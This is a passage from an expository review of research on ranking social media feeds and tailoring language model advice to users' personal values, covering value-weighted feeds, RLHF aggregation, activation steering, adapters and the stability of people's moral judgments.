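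Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Users saw less hostility towards their own side than in the engagement feed, but about as much towards their opponents.

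A small change to how ties were broken reduced this side effect. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible ratings. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the user's own side. The small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking, may also have contributed to the original result, because it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found no such narrowing when young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random ones did, yet contained about as much news from across the political divide.

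People can want to see a post without sharing its values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 US users of X about the Schwartz values and compared their answers with the values expressed in each user's feed of followed accounts and in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. Users tended to follow accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not.

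Replies may explain why X's algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' values. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values, while the posts they replied to matched less well. On average, Democrats replied to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, but X's algorithm gives them a lot of weight. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore get more of them. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers recorded people's interactions for a day after collecting the feeds and did not test whether replying changed what people saw next.

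### Sorting posts by a weighted sum

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a way to rank X posts by each user's values instead. It has four steps:

1. A browser extension collects posts from the user's For You feed.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post on the 19 Schwartz values. A score of 0 means that the post does not support the value, and scores from 1 to 6 record how strongly it does.
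3. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more).
4. The software multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value, adds up the results for each post and sorts the feed from the highest total to the lowest. Tied posts stay in the platform's order.

The formula is the same as the charger's, except that weights can be negative, and the language model provides the grounding. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate it with two users, Jeanne and Jeff, who have opposite preferences. In this simplified version with invented posts, Jeanne gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −1, and Jeff does the reverse.

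| Post | Caring | Achievement | Jeanne's total | Jeff's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick friend | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| A nurse wins an award for her work with patients | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A photo of a cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A colleague announces her promotion | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

Jeanne sees the neighbours first and the promotion last, and Jeff sees the reverse order. The nurse and the cat tie for both of them. If Jeanne decides she does like hearing about her colleagues' successes and moves achievement to 0.25, her totals become 6 for the neighbours, 5 for the nurse, 1.25 for the promotion and 0 for the cat.

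The scoring scale has no negative scores, so a post mocking people who volunteer at food banks gets a 0 for caring, the same as the cat post, even though it contradicts that value. Jeanne's weight on caring therefore cannot push it down her feed, although she would presumably much rather see the cat. Negative scores would let her avoid attacks on the things she values.

Adding up the weighted scores also favours posts that express many values. If Jeanne gave six values a weight of 1, a post that scored 2 on each would total 12 and rank above one that scored 6 on caring alone. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that re-ranked feeds expressed values more strongly overall, because the formula promotes posts with more value content. Someone who asks for more caring posts may therefore get a feed that is more earnest in general.

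The researchers checked the language model's scores against 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. On average, the model's scores differed from the mean human label by 0.95 points, while an individual annotator's labels differed from the mean of the other annotators' labels by 1.07. The model did worse than individual annotators on stimulation, hedonism and achievement, but by no more than 0.21 points.

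Outperforming one annotator is a fairly weak test here, because people disagree about which values a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (2025), which supplied the labelled posts, treats the expression of values as partly subjective. One person might see love of nature in a hunting photo, and another might see cruelty. The average label would then suit neither, and a feed sorted by it could disappoint a user even if the weights on their values were exactly right. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for groups of users who interpret posts differently.

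### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

The first experiment tested one value at a time. In March 2025, 141 US users of X filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each user then saw two feeds side by side, both drawn from about 270 posts in their own For You feed. One showed the top 20 posts in X's order, and the other the 20 that scored highest on a value the user had rated as important. The user then said which feed contained more of that value. Each user did this four times, with a different value each time.

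Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of 564 trials, and 37% of participants were right in all four of their trials, compared with about 6% if everyone had guessed. Half of random guesses would be right, so if participants guessed whenever they did not recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials.

Some values were much easier to spot than others. People recognised caring in 89.7% of trials, but freedom to determine one's own actions in only 62.0%. They recognised avoiding upsetting others in 47.1%, no better than chance, although only 17 trials tested it. A post can avoid upsetting people by leaving things out, which is hard for readers to notice. The researchers suggest that the rates for novelty and independence may have been low because the engagement feed already contained plenty of both.

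In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They adjusted the sliders while watching their feed change, then tried to pick out the feed ranked by their settings from new sets of posts. Those who had changed one value were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more were right 61.5% of the time. After the same correction for guessing, the rates of real recognition are 45% and 23%.

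There was no further significant decline beyond the second slider. People with more sliders did not report significantly more effort, although some with all 19 complained of too much choice and some with fewer complained of too little. An interface with many sliders may therefore be no worse than one with three. But a user who sets many of them often can't tell whether the software has followed her instructions, which makes mistakes harder for her to notice.

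The fall has two possible explanations. A feed ranked by several values at once may blend them until none stands out, or it may reflect them well while the reader struggles to keep them all in mind. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. A designer would fix the ranking in the first case and explain it better in the second, for example by labelling each post with the values that moved it up.

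The experiments also tested whether participants could recognise a feed, not which one they would rather read or how they felt after reading it. A feed of 20 posts about forests would be very easy to recognise but might soon become dull. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for getting all four trials right, so they probably looked more carefully than people usually do when scrolling. The experiments do establish that the whole process, from questionnaire or slider to language model to finished feed, preserves users' weights well enough for many people to see the difference.

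### How the new feeds differed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked more closely at the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. Each had four re-ranked feeds, 188 in total. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the order of posts in these feeds with X's order. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 for no relationship. The average was 0.06, so a pair of posts was in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time.

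They conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values that users want to see. The tau of about 0 supports this less strongly than it appears to, because shuffling the posts at random would give a similar result, and a formula that ignores engagement has little reason to agree with one based on it. Every post had also already passed X's engagement filter, and tau compares only the order of posts within that selection, so it cannot show whether the selection as a whole suited the user. It does show that sorting by values thoroughly reorders a feed, so an error in the weights or the scores would matter.

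The sliders matched people's questionnaire scores only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. The correlation was positive for 93.6% of participants, which is reassuring about both measures because it would be unlikely if they were unrelated. But most of the variation in the sliders remains unexplained. Some of it is probably noise, and some may reflect a real difference between what people value and what they want to read about. For example, someone who cares deeply about her family's safety may not want a feed full of posts about burglaries. A platform that set her weights from a questionnaire would show her those posts, so it should at least let her adjust the weights.

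In the original engagement feeds, the strongest values were hedonism and stimulation (excitement and novelty). The researchers added up each value's scores across the feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. Values centred on the individual averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values centred on other people. After re-ranking, the values concerned with other people's welfare and with nature rose by 4.47, while achievement, power and similar values rose by 1.27. Both rises were modest, since the largest possible was 42.4. Users can only promote posts that are already in the batch, so someone who wants more caring content will not get much if the batch contains little.

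According to Petrova, Epstein and colleagues report that X's algorithm promotes posts about following rules, tradition and keeping society safe, and demotes posts about caring, dependability and nature. This seems to differ from what Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found because they measured how much of each value the For You feed contained, while Epstein and colleagues measured how that feed differed from the posts of accounts people followed. A feed can be full of fun because people post so much of it, even if the algorithm doesn't promote it, so the comparison with followed accounts is better evidence of what the algorithm itself promotes. Both studies found that caring gets little room, and people who used the sliders tended to want more of it.

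### A library of 78 values

Nineteen broad values may not include what a particular user wants. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered a longer list. They collected 145 values from six sources, including classic psychological surveys and studies of online communities, then removed those that a language model could not judge from a single post and merged those that usually appeared together. The remaining 78 include wisdom, equality, humour and "Spam, Reposts, Bots". Many are matters of taste or quality, so a profile built from them describes a person's ideal feed more than their ethics.

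The ranking formula is the same, but it uses scores of 0, 1 or 2 for each post. The main practical difference is that Alexandria works on X itself and re-ranks about 70 posts in five to ten seconds, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their method on a separate site that imitated X.

Ten of 12 people who tried both the full library and a shorter list preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 people used either the full library or one of the six original lists. People with a single list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07 and put more weight on related values such as compassion (0.30) and broad-mindedness (0.23). Kolluri and colleagues think the extra choice let people be more precise. If so, a short list could make someone seem to care about equality when she wanted to read about compassion.

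Only 44 people had the full library, however, and each set weights for about half of its 78 values in a short session, so many of those weights may have been quick reactions. The variation in people's choices is a stronger argument for a long list, since 61.5% of the values were each used by fewer than half of the participants. When people with a single list named something it lacked, the full library had a match about two thirds of the time. It still left out wealth and queer identity, among other things.

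Adding more values to the list would not fix every omission. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop "Diversity of Content" because a single post cannot be diverse. Political balance also depends on the whole feed, and it suffered when Milli and colleagues sorted tweets by what each user wanted to see. Flanigan and Si's pairwise comparisons missed principles about a whole rule for the same reason. A feed can respect such principles only if the software also checks the posts as a group, for instance by reserving some places for views the user does not share.

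### What happens over days and months

All of these tests of value-ranked feeds lasted a single session. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, followed 15 people who watched YouTube Shorts over ten days. Their software lets users describe in words what they want more or less of, such as more science facts and fewer video games. It adds and removes videos, and imitates the user's viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm learns to supply different ones. This partly avoids the problem with the engagement filter, because it changes which videos YouTube supplies.

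Both groups in the study could state preferences and have the software act on them. One group had to remember to do this, while for the other the software occasionally showed a question during a relevant video and updated the feed automatically. People in the prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. They wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% in the other group. The sample of fifteen people was very small, and the preferences were mostly about topics, not morals. But the large gap suggests that a page of value sliders would do little for most users after the first day.

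*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger experiment, which tested values chosen by researchers. The experiment changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people in the United States for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One of its five algorithms promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly.

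Months of seeing posts that the algorithms chose for their good qualities had no detectable effect on people's well-being, and people rated their experience of the platforms slightly lower, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from adding news and from showing posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers could change only what people saw on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same changes might have larger effects. Still, these results are a reason not to expect too much of personal value ranking. Users who chose their own weights might have avoided some of the unwelcome news, but might also have lost the benefit that came with it.

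Long exposure to a ranked feed can also change the user's values. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. If a value-ranked feed has a similar effect, a user who starts with a slight preference for tradition may see more posts that praise it, come to care about it more and move the slider up. Her feed and profile would then match more closely each month, but the match would no longer be good evidence that the profile was right at the start.

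## Fitting a language model's advice to one person's values

A language model writes a new answer for each user, so that person's values can shape the content itself, whereas a feed can only reorder what other people have posted. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes someone who has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. Three older neighbours rely on her to coordinate their medication deliveries, and she gives her sister's newborn twins their late-evening bottle. She asks a chatbot how to think about what matters most.

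With no information about her values, the model recommended staying at home. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had paired this scenario with the profile of a real survey respondent who gave high priority to achievement, independence and material resources. Someone with those priorities might at least want to hear the case for going.

### Why everyone gets the same defaults

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their comparisons to score each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers. The usual reward model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the kidney studies, but developers pool everyone's comparisons and leave out who made each one. The reward model therefore gives an answer the same score whoever is asking.

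Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, this score ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A reward model trained on these comparisons puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this kind of failure and concludes that such training is not value-neutral.

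The score also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. If this makes 80 richer students better off by 1 point each and 20 poorer students worse off by 10 points each, the change wins 80% of the comparisons even though the students lose 120 points in total.

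Some preferences never reach the reward model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose among answers that reflected different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

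Developers usually collect feedback on answers that models have written, so a grieving user who wants a reply that draws on her faith cannot show this if all the answers she is choosing among are secular. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from a model, only 15% of the sets contained one that favoured traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked for four answers representing diverse values in a single request, which shows that the models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

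### Choosing the values that matter for a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh start from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with each person's scores centred on her own average. A language model then rates how relevant each of the 19 Schwartz values is to her question: 0 for irrelevant, 0.5 for partly relevant and 1 for central. The system multiplies the two numbers:

priority of a value = the user's centred score × its relevance to the question

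The system selects the two values with the highest priorities. It also selects up to two relevant values with negative scores, which the answer should play down. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the system doesn't change the answer.

With invented scores, the calculation for the residency might look like this:

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Priority | Effect on the answer |
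|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Favoured |
| Stimulation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Favoured |
| Caring | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Played down |

Stimulation is this user's highest value overall, but achievement comes first because it matters more to this question.

As with the charger, a negative centred score can make a value the person cares about count against an option. A fairly typical person's score for nature is slightly below zero, so if she asked whether to fly or take the train, this method could lead the model to play down nature. A cut-off somewhat below zero would make this less likely.

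The relevance ratings are also the same for everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one situation can raise different values for different people, and suggest that later systems could also learn from each user which values a situation raises.

### Three ways to steer an answer

The simplest way to use the selected values is to put them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The prompt defines the values and tells the model to give advice that is consistent with them but doesn't name them. It also lists the values that should give way.

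Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations instead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for pairs of answers, one of which expressed a value while the other did not, and worked out the main direction in which they differed. To steer an answer, the software adds this direction to the activations in some of the middle layers while the model is writing:

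new activations = old activations + strength × (direction for value 1 + direction for value 2)

The third method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights (the numbers learned in training) and trains small added matrices called adapters. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of the size used here has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each value with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Their first adapters produced very short answers that ignored the trade-offs, because the training examples were short, so the researchers used GPT-4o to expand the examples into full advice.

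### How well the answers matched people's profiles

To train and test these methods, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and either choice is defensible. They collected questionnaires from 959 people in the United States and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. These profiles cover a wide range of values, but their average does not represent a typical population.

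The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For the final test, the researchers paired every profile with 132 scenarios held out of training, giving 20,064 answers per method. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers then compared the order of those ratings with the order of the relevant values in the person's profile, using a rank correlation similar to Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4o separately rated how well the reasoning supported the advice, from 1 to 5.

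| Method | Rank correlation with profile | Logic rating |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

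Telling the model a person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference. Giving it all 19 values helped, but giving it a few relevant ones helped more and damaged the logic less.

Much of this advantage seems to come from telling the model what to play down. In a separate comparison, removing that instruction lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. This makes sense for questions about conflicts, because a model told only that a user values achievement can still put her neighbours first.

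The best combination reached a correlation of 0.522, a large improvement but still moderate, and its logic rating fell from about 4.0 to 3.4. In the residency example, every method that used the person's values recommended going, but the two answers from activation steering never mentioned the neighbours or the twins. Even someone who puts her career first would want advice that considers who will deliver the medication. One of the two answers also seemed to confuse staying at home with "staying with the residency".

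In one study, 52 people rated the logic of the unpersonalised answers 4.10 on average and the logic of those from the best combination 3.88, a much smaller drop than in the language model's ratings. The people agreed with one another only slightly, so neither set of ratings is very precise.

A second study asked 51 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how strongly answers expressed particular values. Some answers were personalised by including the selected values in the prompt. Readers rated the targeted values 4.44 without personalisation and 4.62 with it, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. Their ratings of other values hardly changed, so the prompt mainly affected the intended values. But this effect was small compared with that of the scenario itself. Even in unpersonalised answers, readers rated the targeted values 1.2 points higher than irrelevant ones.

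This small difference is compatible with the rise in rank correlation from 0.131 to 0.372, since a slight change in emphasis can reorder values that were close together. But it suggests that users would find the rise hard to notice. The study did not include the adapters, so the 0.522 result has no equivalent human measure.

Value ratings from a single language model can also be unreliable. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models to score the same texts from −10 (opposes a value) to 10 (supports it). For 48% of the items, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having models rank texts against one another cut this to 29%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rater avoids part of this problem because its scale measures only support. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with those of human readers.

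The same broad pattern held in two replications. On Qwen3-8B, another open model, the best combination raised the correlation from 0.096 to 0.593. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model from Google, the researchers could test only prompts because they had no access to the model's internals. The selected values raised the correlation from 0.064 to 0.354, while the full profile raised it to 0.214.

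### Why some values were harder to express

The methods worked less well for people who prioritised self-enhancement, the part of Schwartz's circle that includes achievement and power. For people whose highest value was power over others, the unpersonalised answers had a correlation of −0.04 with their profiles, and the best method raised this to 0.41. For people who cared most about nature, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Personalisation narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.28 to 0.20.

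Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the cause is the model's default behaviour, which earlier training has made cautious and considerate. It therefore takes little steering to make the model advise looking after others, and more to make it advise seeking status. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues found similar resistance when they used prompts to steer ten models towards or away from 32 values. Claude-4-Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little when told to reject benevolence or universalism, while Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash changed a great deal. The same profile could therefore affect one company's chatbot much more than another's.

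The language models that judge the answers may share these tendencies. The logic judge gave lower ratings to advice that served personal values than to advice that served social ones (3.68 against 3.86), even when the researchers had changed only the prompt. It may have penalised the values rather than the reasoning. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a described user, and found that they systematically favoured certain cultural and stylistic perspectives. Developers who use such models to train or check a personalised assistant could preserve the defaults they are trying to change.

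Two people can fill in the same questionnaire with equal care and get advice that fits one of them much better, which matters for equal treatment. Averaging results across all users would hide this difference, so developers should report them separately for people with different priorities.

Making every value equally easy to express may not be the right goal, though. A developer may reasonably want a model to resist encouraging people to dominate others. But self-enhancement also covers ordinary ambition, such as applying for a promotion, and the published averages do not separate the two.

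### Other ways to represent and combine values

A profile can be a written description instead of a list of scores. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and describe her values in plain language. A second model then used the description to predict her other ratings, on subjects such as offensive language, political opinions and moral judgments.

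In the four larger datasets, these descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. For example, if the ratings reduced the model's prediction error by 10 points, the descriptions reduced it by more than 7. The descriptions also predicted people's answers better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that allowed a comparison. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology already explained much of the difference in people's answers.

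The main advantage of such a profile is that a user can read and correct it. If it said she put "individual liberty" before the common good when she objected only to one vaccine rule, she could edit the sentence. If she saw a score of −0.5 for caring, she would find it much harder to tell what was wrong. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They tested predictions of ratings rather than written advice, and left whether people feel well represented for later work.

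Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, tried to make a single model equally good at expressing opposite preferences. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, takes one scenario with two answers, such as a risky choice and a cautious one, and trains the model on both at once:

total error = weight₁ × error on the risky answer + weight₂ × error on the cautious answer

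Each time, the model receives a description of the preference it should follow, so it learns to switch between preferences. To adapt it to a particular user, the researchers put three examples of her past choices in the prompt.

On a multiple-choice test of value conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B trained on only one side followed that preference 94% of the time and the opposite one 64% of the time. Paired training gave 92% and 86%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture reached 90% and 83%, so most of the improvement came from including both sides in the data. Including both sides could help with values that a model resists, since the training would contain good examples of answers that express them. However, preferences such as taking risks or competing with others are often not about ethics. The method also does not yet follow a person's preferences as they change over time.

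A third approach edits a model's weights by arithmetic. If a developer fine-tunes a model to put honesty before justice, subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives a task vector, which is the change that training made to the weights. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) asked whether reversing this vector would produce a model that puts justice before honesty.

At first, reversing the whole task vector produced nonsense, because it also undid the model's training to answer in the required format. So Agarwal and Choudhury took two models trained on opposite preferences and averaged their task vectors. The preferences roughly cancelled out, leaving what both models had learned about following instructions. They subtracted this average from the first vector, reversed the remainder and added the average back. In the larger of the two language models they tested,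 which had 3 billion parameters, the result was usually almost as accurate as a model trained directly on the reversed preference.

Combining preferences failed. If each value had its own direction in the model's weights, adding "honesty over justice" to "justice over autonomy" should give "honesty over autonomy":

(honesty − justice) + (justice − autonomy) = honesty − autonomy

The resulting models performed at about chance. The preference vectors were more than 80 degrees apart, so they had little in common, and they showed no sign of the shared scale needed to add them. The models were small and the experiment covered only three values, but the result is a reason for caution about building a whole profile by adding separately learned parts.

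Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method also adds value directions together, both when steering activations and when combining adapters. They note that conflicting values could partly cancel, and they combined no more than two values because adding more tended to weaken each one and make the answers less coherent. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues found something similar with prompts. The effects of similar values roughly added up, but when values were opposed, models tended to favor one over the other. When models were given five targets at once, the strongest positive target largely determined the outcome.

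### Newer models and people who want advice

Larger models follow instructions about values more readily, at least when the instructions are simple. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered neutrally and in opposing roles, such as a security official and a civil-rights activist. The answers from those three models shifted in the expected order on all ten values tested. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max also responded strongly to a prompt telling them to follow one supreme principle.

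This suggests that prompts alone may be enough for many uses. But it is easier for a model to play an activist than to reflect a person who cares a good deal about privacy, slightly more about safety and only a little about tradition. The order of the answers also does not show how far they moved, so these results are compatible with the resistance that Kim, Hyeon and colleagues found.

Prompts can also work less well in languages other than English. When Agarwal and Choudhury told GPT-5-mini to put honesty before justice, it did so in 86% of English dilemmas but only 62% of Hindi ones. In Hindi, it chose honesty slightly more often without the instruction.

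It is less clear that people benefit from advice tailored to them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot used a summary of a long survey about their personality, lives and interests. For another, it used notes from earlier conversations, and for a third, it had no personal information.

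People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not find the advice more useful or appropriate than the third group did. After the first session, they also said they were less willing to follow it. The chatbot that relied on notes had none yet on the first day, so at least in that group, the instructions to personalise, rather than anything the chatbot knew about them, may have put people off. The group with the survey summaries gradually caught up.

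The chatbots in this trial did not use value profiles, and the researchers assigned the topics, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from matching advice to someone's values when they face a real dilemma. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not answer this question either. They measured whether answers matched a profile rather than whether people preferred them, because someone can like an answer for its tone or clarity.

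People rarely bring such dilemmas to chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from real conversations and found that 92 asked for personal advice, of which 23 involved a clear conflict between values. They may have missed conflicts that emerged later in a conversation or in other kinds of task, but a value profile would be of little use for most requests.

Talking to a chatbot can also affect the values a profile is meant to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that brief conversations with each of three commercial models moved people's reported values towards openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from tradition, security and concern for others. The shift had receded by the next task. To keep profiles accurate, designers should avoid giving users the questionnaire straight after a chat.

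## Whether people's moral judgments are stable enough to model

A conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's answers to a values questionnaire, but people also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. A profile built from one evening's answers may therefore reflect temporary judgments more than lasting ones. Researchers have asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over several days to find out how often their answers change.

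### Ten sessions in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the repeats harder to notice. They ran two experiments and analysed only participants who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in one experiment and 52 in the other.

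In the larger experiment, participants were at least 99% consistent on three pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answer when a pair was repeated.

Few of these changes look like slips, because the software asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in under 2% of the repeated trials. Haste does not explain them either, since on one controversial pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The closeness of the decision, judged by the weights the researchers had inferred for each person, mattered most. One pair produced 99% consistency even though the patients differed on all five features, because the differences clearly favoured one patient.

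Wavering over close calls does the driver little harm. If her weight on the environment is near 0.36, night and noon charging score almost the same, so she loses almost nothing whichever one the charger picks. Boerstler and colleagues point out that kidney allocation is different, because the choice matters to the patients even when the person choosing is indifferent between them. No patient should miss out on a kidney because of that person's passing mood.

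The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, so people seem to agree with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agree with others.

That comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. A model fitted to 60 answers contains some error even if the person never wavers. In simulations of people who followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, so real people were about 9 points below the level expected from perfect consistency, rather than 20. The models used to compare strangers also had an advantage, because each drew on all of a person's sessions and so contained less error.

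### Unstable answers and unstable models

Keswani and colleagues repeated this design with many more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*, the kidney study that also asked participants to rank the features. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart.

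Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including waiting time, child dependants and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two pairs with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

Response instability is how often a person departs from her own usual answer to a repeated question:

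response instability = 1 − (times she gave her usual answer / times she saw the question)

Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times has a response instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. People who considered more features were also less stable. Those who took longer to answer were less stable too, but the effect was smaller.

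These percentages can make people's judgments seem more stable than they are. The usual answer is whichever one a person gave more often, so nobody can score above 50%, and someone who flipped a coil all six times over three sessions would score about 34% on average. The measure also understates how often two answers will differ. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

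Model instability concerns a person's whole way of deciding. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session's answers, had the models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs, and measured how far two sessions' models agreed beyond what chance would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Fitting error lowers all these scores, but there is no obvious reason it would lower them more for sessions further apart, so the trend is some evidence that people's judgments really changed.

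The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures. "Unstable" here therefore means less stable than the typical participant.

| Answers | Models | People | How their decisions changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but began by using more features |
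| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models seem to have weighed the same considerations each time and found many of the cases hard, so unstable answers need not mean that a person's values have changed.

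### Predicting people who change their answers

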